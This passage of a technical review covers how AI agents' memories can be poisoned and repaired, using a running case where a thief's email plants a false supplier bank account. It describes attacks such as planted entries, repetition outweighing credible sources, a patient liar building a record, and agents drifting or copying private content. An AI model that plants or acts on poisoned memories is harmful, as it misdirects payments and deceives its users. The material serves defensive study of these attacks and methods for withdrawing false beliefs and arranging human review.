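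Suppose a thief has planted 9023 in the assistant's memory, and the assistant believes it with probability 0.9. Harlow's real bookkeeper, whom the assistant trusts at 0.8, then writes that the account is still 4417. There are four possibilities:

| Bookkeeper | Correct account | Probability before the message | Chance of reporting 4417 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 9023 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
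| Reliable | 4417 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Unreliable | 9023 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Unreliable | 4417 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.18, so the assistant's belief in 9023 falls to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Its trust in the bookkeeper falls by almost half, to 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44, even though the bookkeeper told the truth.

This creates a feedback loop, because the bookkeeper's next message will carry less weight. In this model, a report from a source with trust t has a likelihood ratio of (1 + t) / (1 − t), which is 9 at a trust of 0.8 but only 2.6 at 0.44. A stronger false belief does more damage. If the assistant had counted copies of the thief's email as separate evidence and reached a belief of 0.99, the bookkeeper's message would have lowered that belief only to 0.92 and cut trust in the bookkeeper to 0.07.

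#### The advantage of speaking first

The thief may have gained the advantage only by writing first. Suppose the assistant initially considered the two accounts equally likely to be correct and trusted both senders at 0.8. The thief's email would raise the belief in 9023 to 0.9 and leave trust in the thief at 0.8. The bookkeeper's message would then have the effects shown in the table. If the bookkeeper had written first, trust in the thief would have fallen to 0.44 instead.

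Merdes and colleagues trace such order effects to updating one report at a time. After a report arrives, the truth of the claim and the reliability of its source are no longer independent, but a system that saves one number for each loses the connection between them. If the assistant considered both messages together, it would lower its trust in each sender to 0.44, whichever message came first. This would require keeping every report and recalculating from the beginning each time. Its belief about the account would then depend only on its initial trust in the senders, so the revised trust scores would not affect it.

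#### Simulations of the feedback loop

Merdes and colleagues also tested whether revising trust in this way makes beliefs more accurate. Simulated agents received ten reports from one source about a yes-or-no question. Some used Bovens and Hartmann's model, updating after each report, and others used a model by Olsson (2011), which keeps a Beta distribution over the source's accuracy and can represent a source that always lies. Agents that started with no view on the question did about as well with either model as agents that never changed their initial trust. None of them learned that a source always lied. An agent that starts out trusting a consistent liar comes to believe the lie, and each repetition then seems to confirm that the source is reliable.

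Knowing how often such claims are true helped Olsson's agents estimate how reliable their sources were. The assistant knows that suppliers rarely change banks, so it could reasonably become suspicious of an address that announced new accounts for ten suppliers in a month. But when such claims were almost always true or almost always false, agents that knew this nearly ignored the reports. An assistant that did the same would miss the rare supplier that really had changed banks.

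Agents that share information can make the loop worse. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) simulated networks of 50 agents using Olsson's model. Agents that talked to each other and revised their trust approached the truth faster at first than those with fixed trust. But in some runs they split into stable groups with opposite beliefs, because an agent that had come to see a source as a liar treated its reports as evidence against what they claimed. An agent that works alone with fixed trust learns slowly but will eventually reach the truth if its source is right more often than not.

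### Changing trust only after a check

The loop disappears if trust changes only after someone has independently established the truth. In the example, the bookkeeper's score would stay at 0.8 until the assistant phoned Harlow, then rise while the thief's fell. Jlassi and colleagues use this rule in their shared memory.

The main drawback is that scores change slowly. If the assistant checks one claim in twenty, a source that never errs must make about 700 claims before its Wilson bound reaches 0.9. Many suppliers will never make that many, so their scores will stay close to neutral.

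The claims an assistant checks are also unrepresentative. If it phones to verify only suspicious messages, it will record a high share of frauds and mistakes, and it will underestimate sources whose routine claims it never checks. Checking some claims at random would correct this, but most of those calls would only confirm what the assistant already believed.

Checks can also be wrong. Von Sydow and colleagues point out that outcome-based scores assume perfectly reliable outcomes, and that justifying this assumption may lead to an endless regress. They accept that the distinction still works in practice, because some results are certain enough by ordinary standards. Harlow's confirmation by phone is such a result if the phone number came from the January contract, but not if it came from the September email. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow,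 2018) identifies conditions in which no strategy for estimating the quality of evidence leads to accurate beliefs.

Imperfect feedback can still expose some bad sources. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which of two policies, blue or green, was better for an imaginary planet. On each round, a news station reported how many of its five experts favoured blue. Some stations were usually right, some answered at random and some were usually wrong. Others were biased towards blue, and their experts backed it 90% of the time when blue was better and 50% of the time when green was. When people saw the true answer after each round, they generally learned how to treat each kind of station. With less certain feedback, they could still tell stations that were usually right from those that were usually wrong, but they struggled to notice the bias.

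Bias changes what a report means. If three of the biased station's five experts back blue, blue has only a 19% chance of being the better policy, because more of them would usually back blue if it were better. Schulz and colleagues therefore model the ideal learner with two Beta distributions, one for the station's accuracy when blue is better and one for when green is. Dawid and Skene's model similarly keeps separate error rates for each true answer.

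### Letting the agent look for itself

An agent could get more checked outcomes by looking some of them up. In *environment-probing curation*, described by Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory*, a separate agent called the curator manages the memory after each task:

1. It reads the record of the task and the grade, and proposes something to remember.
2. It uses read-only tools, such as database queries, to test the proposal. It can check whether the claim still holds, whether it holds in other cases, and whether there is a shorter way to do the task.
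3. It saves, narrows, corrects or drops the memory.

The curator can't change anything outside the memory. It runs after the user has received an answer, so its checks don't slow the task down.

The test used 40 questions about a company database whose structure changed without warning after question 20. Without memory, an agent running on GPT-5.4 answered 39% correctly. It reached 70% with a curator that only read records of past tasks, and 73% with one that could also probe the database. The three-point difference is well within the uncertainty of the results. Probing also reduced the average number of queries per question from 5.6 to 4.7, though the reported savings leave out the cost of running the curator. In one example, the curator that only read records still recommended a table by its old name, while the probing curator had saved the new one.

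Suresh and colleagues used probes to improve memories, not to score sources, but the same probes could supply outcomes for a trust record. When a probe confirms or refutes a claim, the system can add one to the source's count of right or wrong claims. The tests they describe didn't include attackers, and an attacker would try to control what the probe reads. If the thief has already gotten 9023 into the supplier database, a probe that checks the database would confirm the number and raise the thief's score.

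### A long honest record before one large lie

An assistant can't be sure what a source will do next from its record, even if every check in that record was reliable. Suppose a sender makes 99 true claims about small invoices, and the assistant checks them all. The Beta average is now 0.99 and the Wilson bound is 0.96. The sender then gives a false account number for a $50,000 invoice. After the fraud is discovered, the average falls only to 0.98.

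Before the lie, this sender's record was identical to an honest supplier's, so no formula based only on the record could have distinguished them. Discounting older claims doesn't help, because the recent ones were also true. Weighting claims by the amount of money involved doesn't help if the lie concerns a larger sum than any earlier claim. Keeping a separate score for each subject makes the fraud harder, since a good record on invoice amounts would no longer count towards claims about bank accounts. But a patient thief could still build a good record on bank accounts by reporting real changes at small suppliers.

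The assistant can limit the damage by considering how much it stands to lose. If a phone call costs $10 in staff time and a source is wrong 1% of the time, a call is worthwhile for any claim that puts more than $1,000 at risk:

amount at risk = cost of a check / probability that the claim is false = 10 / 0.01 = $1,000

This calculation assumes that a source is equally accurate whatever the payment's size, but a thief chooses to lie when the amount is large. It is therefore safer to apply a fixed limit to every source, however high its score. The limit should apply to the total the assistant has paid on a source's word since the last check, because a thief could otherwise split a large fraud into small payments. A change of bank account affects every later payment to the supplier, so it can exceed the limit even when the next invoice is small.

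### How language models weigh sources unaided

A developer might skip this record-keeping, show the model who said what, and let it decide. Early research left open how well this works. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) notes that a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues examined how the relevance and style of evidence affect whether models find it convincing, but not how its source does.

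Schuster, Gautam and Markert gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or organisation, and measured how much naming the sources shifted the models' choice between them. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

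Repetition could reverse this order. When a social media user's table appeared twice, the models' preference shifted towards it by an average of 30 percentage points, and they chose it over the government's version. Attributing a single copy of the table to two users shifted the preference by only 6 points, even though two sources then agreed. The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources. A memory that retrieves both the September email and a note repeating its number would have the same effect. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order. Additional training combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect by almost 80% in one small model.

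A model's answers about which sources it trusts don't reliably predict its choices. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the models significantly favoured one kind of source when asked about credibility and the other when they had to choose between conflicting facts.

Models adjust their source preferences to the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) attached different journal names to equivalent research papers. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but 19% of the time when it was computer vision. When models picked news articles, an instruction not to favour any outlet made little difference and sometimes strengthened the bias. The form of a name also mattered. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle.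 Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such weaknesses by inventing deceptive names.

These two studies used mostly older or smaller models, but newer ones show similar preferences in live web searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on finding products, hotels and research papers. It analysed pairs of results in which one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other and the agent selected only one. When the worse result came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent typically selected the worse one 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sites were reversed. The rates may differ for conflicting facts, such as two bank account numbers, because the agents were choosing between options rather than deciding what to believe.

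Training can create such a preference. Song and colleagues invented shop names and trained three small models to pick the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time between equally good products. When it appeared on the better product half the time, they showed no preference. The models had learned something like a trust score, but the examples they learned it from may not match the sources an agent deals with.

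The preference was also stronger when information was missing. Agents sometimes assumed that a favoured shop would be cheap when its listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models tested. An invoice assistant that receives only a supplier's name and a number may likewise make assumptions about the supplier. Showing it the checked record for that source and subject would leave it less to assume.

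A model's apparent certainty is no substitute for such a record. Developers sometimes measure certainty by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer stays the same. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Adding misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, cut its accuracy from 100% to 33.8%. Answers held up better when the model also knew related facts, which suggests testing its knowledge of those facts as well as the claim itself. The model has no such knowledge of Harlow's account number from training, so it depends entirely on what it retrieves from memory.

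## Withdrawing a false belief and what was built on it

Suppose the assistant accepted the September email and paid Harlow's October invoice to 9023. In November, Harlow's bookkeeper phones to ask why the invoice is still unpaid, and the user discovers that the email was fraudulent. The assistant must now withdraw a belief it has already acted on.

*Retraction* means an agent stops relying on a belief but keeps a record of it and of the reason for withdrawing it. Deleting removes the record too. Overwriting replaces the old value with a new one. Forgetting lets an entry fade because it is old or seldom used, whether or not it is true.

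The record is useful because the thief may write again in January, and if the assistant has deleted 9023, the number will look new. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from an industry summit, recommends that agents represent what they know to be false, including rejected hypotheses and excluded options. MemLineage, the system by Ouyang and Hou that passes distrust from a memory to whatever derives from it, keeps every entry. To mark one as removed, it adds a signed marker, called a tombstone, that names the entry and the reason for removing it, so an attacker can't quietly delete evidence.

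Withdrawing the false entry isn't enough, because by November other entries depend on it. The assistant's September summary records that Harlow has a new bank. Under a payment rule, the assistant pays Harlow's routine invoices to 9023 without asking. The purchasing agent has its own note of the number. If the assistant withdraws only the original entry, it will follow the payment rule and send the next payment to the thief too.

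### Keeping the reasons for each belief

Jon Doyle addressed this problem in 1979 with the *truth maintenance system*, a program that stores the reasons for each belief alongside the belief itself. Each reason, called a justification, lists the premises it needs and any exceptions that would defeat it. The program labels a belief "in" if it currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't:

a belief is in if at least one of its justifications has every premise in and every exception out

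When a premise's label changes to "out", the program rechecks the beliefs that depend on it, then the beliefs that depend on those, until no more labels change. The table shows what happens when the assistant withdraws the email's claim.

| Entry | Justification | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's account is 9023 | The email | Out |
| Summary: Harlow has a new bank | The 9023 entry | Out |
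| Rule: pay routine invoices to 9023 | The 9023 entry together with the user's permission to pay routine invoices | Out |
| Purchasing agent's note of 9023 | The email | Out |
| Harlow allows 30 days for payment | Either the email or the contract | Still in |
| Harlow's account is 4417 | The contract, unless the account is 9023 | In again |

The assistant withdraws the payment rule even though the user's permission still stands, because the rule depends on both premises. It keeps the 30-day term because the contract supports that term independently of the email. It also restores the old account number without anyone entering it again, which is possible only because it had kept the number.

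The record of the October payment should stay, because the payment happened and the user will need the record to try to recover the money. But it must not count as evidence for 9023. A similar problem arises if the assistant cites its own summary as a second reason to believe 9023. The entry and the summary would then support each other even after the email was withdrawn. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every chain of support to start outside the loop.

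Johan de Kleer's 1986 version labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it. The 30-day term has two such sets, one containing the contract and the other the email, while 9023 has only one, containing the email. To see what would hold if the email were false, the program looks for beliefs with a set that doesn't include the email. The assistant could use these labels before the phone call, while it's unclear whether the email is honest, to compare both possibilities without relabelling everything. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

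### Choosing which beliefs to give up

A truth maintenance system can trace a contradiction back to its premises, but it still needs a way to choose which premise to give up. The standard theory of that choice is *AGM*, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything they logically imply. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a history of the field, describe its three operations:

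- *Expansion*, K + α, adds the belief α and removes nothing.
- *Contraction*, K ÷ α, removes beliefs until the rest no longer imply α.
- *Revision*, K * α, adds α and removes what conflicts with it.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first contracts by the opposite of α, written ¬α, and then adds α:

K * α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α

AGM also requires *minimal change*, which means giving up no more beliefs than necessary. Suppose the assistant believes that the contract lists 4417 and that accounts listed in contracts are current, which together imply that 4417 is current. If Harlow later confirms a genuine change of bank, the assistant has to give up one of the two beliefs but not both. In AGM, the choice depends on a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives little guidance on where this ranking comes from. Here the assistant can check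 what the contract lists by rereading it, so it should give up the belief that accounts listed in contracts are current.

#### The recovery postulate

One of AGM's rules, the *recovery postulate*, has caused a long dispute. It requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything the agent lost:

K ⊆ (K ÷ α) + α

The rule has some intuitive appeal. In an example from *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, someone believes they have money for the cinema, then realises that their wallet is at home. If they then find the wallet in a coat pocket, their earlier beliefs should return. The paper treats recovery as a form of minimal change and argues that some such rule is necessary, even if the original is too permissive.

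But recovery can also restore a false belief that came from a fraud. Suppose the assistant believed that Harlow had changed accounts only because it believed the new account was 9023. After the phone call in November, it contracts the belief that Harlow has changed accounts. In March, the bookkeeper phones to say that Harlow has now changed accounts and will post the details. Under recovery, adding this true belief restores the belief that the new account is 9023, because the contraction kept the statement "if Harlow has changed accounts, the new one is 9023". That statement followed from the old beliefs and doesn't by itself imply that Harlow has changed accounts.

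Sven Ove Hansson and others have used examples like this to criticise recovery. *Studies on Brutal Contraction and Severe Withdrawal* (2016) lists several alternatives without recovery, including severe withdrawal, in which the agent gives up every belief it holds no more firmly than the one it is removing. An agent can also avoid the problem by storing only a *belief base*, a finite list of explicit statements, and working out the consequences as needed. If the email's claim is the only relevant statement in the base, withdrawing it leaves no leftover "if" statement. Belief bases are common in practice because full belief sets are usually infinite, as *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) explains.

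#### Refusing new information

Standard AGM revision treats new information as certainly correct, so revising by the September email would replace 4417 with 9023. Variants known as non-prioritised revision drop this assumption. In *credibility-limited revision*, for example, the agent revises its beliefs only if the new claim passes a credibility test. A provenance-based limit on trust could serve as that test.

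Exact AGM revision is also computationally hard. Almeida and Casals report that its operations are generally co-NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. Practical systems therefore use approximations or restrict what a belief can express.

### Memory systems that withdraw beliefs

In *LatticeMind*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give each memory one of four statuses: proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. A claim that loses a conflict stays in the store as contested or superseded, along with its evidence. They tested the system on 75 questions from ConflictBank, a benchmark of contradictory sources, and replaced names such as "authoritative source" with neutral labels. LatticeMind answered 97% correctly, compared with 63% for a single model that read all the evidence and 61% for a majority vote.

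ConflictBank tests whether a system can choose between rival claims, but not whether it can withdraw what a false claim has already produced. In a second test, on simulated software projects, explicit statuses did help with reconstructing the past. LatticeMind scored 77% on questions about when things had changed, while the best summary method scored 38%. On two series of changes from one real project, however, LatticeMind scored 51% and a simple summary scored 61%.

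A system needs links between entries to find what depends on a withdrawn belief. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial system that never edits an entry. A correction creates a new revision with a "supersedes" link to the old one and moves a pointer to the new revision. An operation called AnalyzeImpact follows "depends on" links to list the conclusions that may need re-evaluation.

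Park proves that this design satisfies AGM's basic revision postulates for simple facts, such as "Harlow, account, 4417". He rejects the recovery postulate because the store already keeps every old revision. Kumiho passed all 49 automated checks of these properties, which shows that the software follows its specification but not that agents record the right links. The postulates also require the system to accept new information, so something else has to screen the thief's email before the assistant submits it as a correction. Otherwise, the system will make 9023 current.

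#### Repairing what depended on the belief

MemTX goes further and repairs the dependent entries. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, separate recording an observation from committing to it as a belief. When the system retracts a belief, it follows the recorded links and treats each dependent item according to its type:

- It revokes derived beliefs.
- It quarantines summaries and shared copies so that the agent can rebuild them from the remaining sources.
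- It marks reversible actions for reversal and logs irreversible ones as "leaked".

For Harlow, MemTX would quarantine the September summary and, if the bank can't reverse the October payment, log the payment as leaked. Even when an action is reversible, MemTX only records that someone should undo it.

MemTX is less selective than Doyle's system. It deactivates everything derived from the retracted belief, so if the record of the 30-day term listed both the email and the contract as origins, the assistant would lose the term and have to establish it again. In a scripted run of difficult cases, MemTX revoked everything it should have in the longest chains, but the correct final belief was missing.

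The researchers tested MemTX against eight other methods on 90 cases they had written, including 30 harmless ones to penalise excessive blocking. MemTX came first with four of five models, completing 81% to 96% of the cases. With the strongest model, GPT-5.5, it completed 76%, and another method that also revokes dependent entries completed 78%, a statistical tie. In a separate test of 24 refund tasks, MemTX never took an irreversible action based on a false value with any model, while that other method did so in a quarter of the tasks with GPT-5.5. Removing the repair of dependent entries lowered MemTX's score on the 90 cases by about 11 percentage points.

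An agent could instead restore its whole memory to an earlier state. *MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a different system despite the name, keeps a journal of snapshots for this purpose. In the paper's tests, it restored the complete set of active memories after faults that had changed several entries, without knowing which ones. This suits a fault that someone notices quickly. In November, restoring the snapshot from before the September email would also erase every true fact the assistant had learned since.

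### Derivations that nobody recorded

Any repair that works by following links misses entries that have none. Suppose that in October, with its September summary in context, the assistant writes in a note on cash flow, "Harlow's payments now go through the new bank." The note doesn't contain 9023, so a search for the number won't find it. If the assistant didn't record the summary as the note's origin, no link leads to the note either.

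Li and colleagues acknowledge that MemTX never repairs a derivation that nobody recorded. In one group of their difficult cases, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. GPT-5.5, for example, didn't record the content's source, so MemTX had no link to check. All nine methods failed every case in this group with every model.

MemLineage reduces the problem by automatically treating the most recently retrieved memories as the origins of whatever the agent writes next. This fails if the agent writes without searching first and declares no origin. By default, MemLineage then treats the new memory as trusted, and the attack succeeded when this was tested. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rest on a memory with no recorded origin. It stopped the attack but also blocked one of four harmless tasks, the one in which the user had directly saved an instruction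 to send an email.

Another approach is to infer the missing links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes StateGraph, which first looks for pairs of memories that might be connected, using clues such as a shared task or the word "because". It then uses a language model to judge whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer valid and all other evidence stayed the same. For the cash-flow note, the model would judge whether Harlow's payments would still go through a new bank if the account were not 9023.

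StateGraph records a strict dependency between two memories if the second would no longer hold without the first. The dependency is weak if the second would only become doubtful or would still be supported by other evidence. When a belief is withdrawn, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent memory only if it has no independent support. It marks a weakly dependent memory as uncertain if nothing else supports it.

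Wang and colleagues compared StateGraph on 50 test cases with their own reconstruction of CUPMEM, the method from STALE that checks related memories when a new memory is written. They scored how accurately each system identified the affected memories, penalising both missed and wrongly flagged ones. StateGraph led by 6.9 points when the effect was one step away and by 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away. It used about 12,500 tokens per case, compared with CUPMEM's 90,600. These results come from a small benchmark that the researchers wrote themselves. StateGraph can also miss a dependency if its initial search doesn't pair the two memories.

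### Drift without a false entry

An agent's outlook can change even when every entry in its memory is true, and then there is no false belief to withdraw. Suppose the assistant's notes record that Harlow's invoices have always been correct, that the user twice approved a payment without a purchase order, and that the user once complained about too many questions. After a year of such notes, the assistant may start to pay Harlow's unusual invoices without checking, even though none of the notes contains an instruction to do so.

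Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, recorded models' positions on moral, safety and political questions, had the models debate or read at length, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated position 54.7% of the time. Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts by political and historical figures. The models' choices between tools that implied different positions also shifted, though not always by the same amount as their stated positions.

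The researchers then tried to find which sentences caused the shift. In a smaller test, they masked up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to each question, but this didn't consistently reduce it. With 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still changed its position 90% of the time after reading conservative texts. The overall framing of the material seemed to cause the shift, so removing individual entries from an agent's memory might not reverse drift either. The study measured opinions immediately after a single long session. It didn't test whether the shifts last or whether beliefs about facts, such as account numbers, change in the same way.

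AGM is of little help here because it assumes that an agent's beliefs are explicit statements. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) points out that an agent's beliefs may instead be spread across its memory, retrieved text, summaries and the model's parameters.

It may be easier to detect drift by comparing changes in belief with the evidence for them. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) does this for the beliefs of users who talk to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. The benchmark logs the new evidence in each session, which helps to separate users who changed their minds because of evidence from those whom the model nudged. Of the seven models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those that adapted strongly to the user were prone to drift, while those that stuck closely to facts missed genuine changes of mind.

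A developer could apply the same idea by testing the invoice assistant every month on a fixed set of cases, such as an email announcing a new account. If its decisions change and the log contains no new evidence or instruction that explains the change, its outlook has probably drifted. The developer can also put the most important rules in the payment tool instead of the memory. If the tool rejects any new account that nobody has confirmed by phone, a year of friendly notes about Harlow can't weaken that rule.

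## When a person should review a change to memory

A payment tool that rejects every unconfirmed account number protects the company's money, but someone still has to confirm the numbers. The assistant changes its memory too many times a week for anyone to check every change, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones a person should review.

An assistant that can't settle a conflict by itself can do three things. It can abstain and keep both 4417 and 9023 on record, which does almost no harm until Harlow's next invoice arrives. It can ask for more evidence, for instance by having someone phone Harlow. Models seldom ask unprompted, as the TANGLE results showed, so a developer has to build the request into the system. Or it can send the change to a reviewer, a person with the authority to accept or reject it.

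A reviewer who sees only the September email knows no more about Harlow's bank than the assistant does, so reviewing a change to bank details helps little unless the reviewer also makes the phone call. A review without new evidence helps when the reviewer already knows something the assistant doesn't, for example that the company stopped using Harlow in August.

### When a review is worth its cost

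Let p be the probability that a change is wrong, L the loss if the assistant stores it anyway, c the share of wrong changes that a review catches, and r the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the expected cost is p × (1 − c) × L + r, because some errors get past the reviewer. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the total, which happens when

p × c × L > r

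The $1,000 threshold calculated earlier for phone calls is correct only if a call exposes every false claim. If calls expose only 80% of them, the threshold rises to 10 / (0.01 × 0.8) = $1,250.

Reviewers also reject some true changes, which could leave the assistant paying an account that Harlow has closed. If they reject a share f of true changes, and each wrong rejection costs D, then (1 − p) × f × D should be added to r on the right-hand side. This extra term can exceed the cost of the reviewer's time when nearly all changes are true.

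The loss L depends on what the company does with the belief:

L = actions before anyone notices × loss per action × share nobody can recover + cost of repairs

Suppose the company pays Harlow $3,000 a month, would notice a fraud after two payments, and could recover half the money through its bank. Leaving repairs aside, L is 2 × 3,000 × 0.5 = $3,000. If the email and the website count as independent, the chance that 9023 is wrong is 55%. A $10 call that catches 80% of errors then saves 0.55 × 0.8 × 3,000 = $1,320 on average. If three other agents made similar payments from the same entry, L would be $12,000, and someone would have to repair four memories instead of one. A note about Harlow's opening hours might be wrong 5% of the time and cost $5 when it is, so reviewing it would save 20 cents on average.

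Reversibility also affects when the review has to happen. If the bank lets the company cancel a payment for two days, the assistant can schedule the payment now and have someone check it tomorrow.

### Reviewing a week of updates

Most updates are legitimate, so a filter usually selects the ones a person reviews. Suppose the assistant makes 200 updates a week, and 2 of them are poisoned. The filter flags 90% of the poisoned updates and 5% of the legitimate ones, and a reviewer catches 80% of the poisoned updates that the filter flags.

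| | Poisoned | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates in a week | 2 | 198 | 200 |
| Updates the filter flags | 1.8 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Poisoned updates the reviewer stops | 1.44 | | |

The reviewer sees about 12 updates a week, of which 15% are poisoned. Together, the filter and the reviewer stop 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the poisoned updates. The remaining 0.56 a week get through, or about 29 a year.

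At $10 a review, checking a flagged update is worthwhile if a false one would cost more than 10 / (0.154 × 0.8), or about $81. Only about one in a thousand of the updates that the filter passes is poisoned, so the threshold for those is about $12,000. Most of them don't need review by a person, but a new bank account for a supplier that receives large payments may.

### Leaving close conflicts open

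Jlassi and colleagues call their scoring system for shared memory the Conflict Resolution Tracer. It uses fixed rules instead of a language model, so someone can replay a decision and see which part of the score produced it. Each kind of evidence has a level:

| Evidence | Level |
|---|---|
| User input that the system has verified as coming from the user | 1.00 |
| Database record | 0.90 |
| Tool output | 0.85 |
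| Document | 0.75 |
| An agent's word alone | 0.30 |
| Unsigned or unverified evidence | 0.10 |

The system multiplies the level by the evidence's relevance and ignores the agent's stated confidence. It then averages the result with the claim's recency and the source's trust score. Recency starts at 1 and, by default, halves every 24 hours. A source with no record gets a trust score of 0.5.

The default settings would fail in the Harlow case. The January contract has a recency of almost 0, an evidence level of 0.75 and a neutral trust of 0.5, for a score of 0.42. The September email, if it counts as unverified, has a recency of 1, an evidence level of 0.10 and the same trust, for a score of 0.53. The gap exceeds the 0.05 limit for abstaining, so 9023 would replace 4417. If recency halved every six months instead, the scores would be close enough for the system to abstain. Jlassi and colleagues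 suggest fitting the weights and the threshold to each domain, which is necessary for a memory of bank accounts.

The comparison with last-write-wins described earlier also included a third test, on rumours. Each pair of figures in the table lists last-write-wins first and the Tracer second. A wrong overwrite means choosing a wrong value when the right one was available.

| Test | Cases decided (%) | Accuracy on decided cases (%) | Wrong overwrites |
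|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours on Twitter | 100 / 74 | 16.0 / 17.7 | Not measurable |
| Questions answered from web sources | 89 / 21 | 38.4 / 42.2 | 54 / 4 |
| Synthetic memory | 97 / 58 | 58.8 / 69.2 | 777 / 254 |

Only the accuracy gain on the synthetic memory was statistically significant. Wrong overwrites fell from 54 to 4 mostly because the Tracer decided fewer cases: 102 of the web questions, compared with 443 for last-write-wins. The error rate per decision also fell significantly. At the last-write-wins error rate, 102 decisions would have produced about 12 wrong overwrites.

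Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong overwrite is compared with a case left open. Jlassi and colleagues propose choosing the settings that minimise the combined harm from both. On the synthetic memory, the Tracer made 523 fewer wrong overwrites but left about 1,340 more cases open, so by this measure it is the better choice if a wrong overwrite is more than 2.6 times as harmful as an open case. On the web questions, the threshold is 6.8 times. The harm from a misdirected payment to Harlow would easily exceed either threshold.

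When the Tracer abstains, it keeps the old claim active and stores the new one as pending, which doesn't by itself bring in a person. An assistant that reads only active claims would keep paying 4417. The payment step has to check for pending claims too, and ask someone when it finds one.

### Review at writing, at use and at intervals

Reviewing a change before the assistant stores it keeps a mistake from spreading to other entries and agents. But the reviewer doesn't yet know what the entry will affect, and many entries never affect anything. In the sleeper-poisoning tests, for example, only 3% of attacks succeeded when the later request was on an unrelated topic.

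*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for memory operations that includes this kind of review. When an agent proposes to store, delete or merge a memory, the system compares the proposal with the existing memories and shows a person the difference. For Harlow, the person would see 4417 changing to 9023. The new entry stays hidden from searches until the person approves it. The person can also reject it or merge it with an existing entry, and a log records who decided.

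This review is off by default, so an agent that follows a thief's instructions can store 9023 without approval unless the developer has set a rule requiring it. An optional feature starts approving a type of change automatically once the reviewer has made the same decision several times. This saves time on routine changes, but a patient thief could send honest-looking updates until changes of that type no longer need a person's approval.

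Reviewing at use means that a person checks a memory just before the agent acts on it. Before a payment, for example, the payment tool has both the account number and the amount, so the reviewer can see what is at stake. The reviewer can also skip the thousands of entries that no payment depends on. But copies of the memory may already have spread by then, and the payment has to wait for the reviewer's answer.

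Reviewing changes at intervals is easier to fit into a working week. A list of every bank account that changed since Monday might also reveal a pattern that single reviews miss, such as many changes announced by one sender. But if the assistant has already made payments to a changed account, a later review can only limit the damage.

#### Checking which memories an agent used

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines all of these for coding agents. Before each task, the system proposes new memories, flags old ones that look outdated or contradictory, and saves only the changes the developer approves. It then lists the memories it plans to use and how it expects to use each one. While the agent works, it cites the memories it is following, and the developer can stop it at any citation.

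After the task, a separate model call audits each memory in the list and marks whether it was violated, shaped the work, didn't apply, or had no visible effect. Because the audit covers the whole exchange, it can find violations the agent never mentioned. In one example, a rule required prices in whole cents, and the agent charged 12.5 instead of 1250. The audit flagged the line, and the developer made the rule compulsory for the next task.

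Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people, who each built two small web applications over about two hours. One group used MemoSync, another used automatic memory, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent. MemoSync users scored 59.8% on the programming tasks, compared with 47.7% with automatic memory and 51.1% with the text file. The agent's stored memory also matched what users wanted more closely with MemoSync, at 88% compared with 78% with automatic memory and 66% with the text file.

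People who could open the agent's whole memory as a text file at any time judged what it remembered less accurately than either of the other groups. MemoSync users averaged 70 checks and 25 corrections, far more than the other groups, yet reported about the same workload. A study of a few hours can't show whether they would keep this up for a year. Nine developers who used MemoSync for a week liked the control, but several wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions and preferences they had already stated.

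The study had no attackers, and it measured whether the memory matched what users wanted, not whether the memory was true. A user who believed the September email would have counted 9023 as a perfect match.

### OWASP's advice

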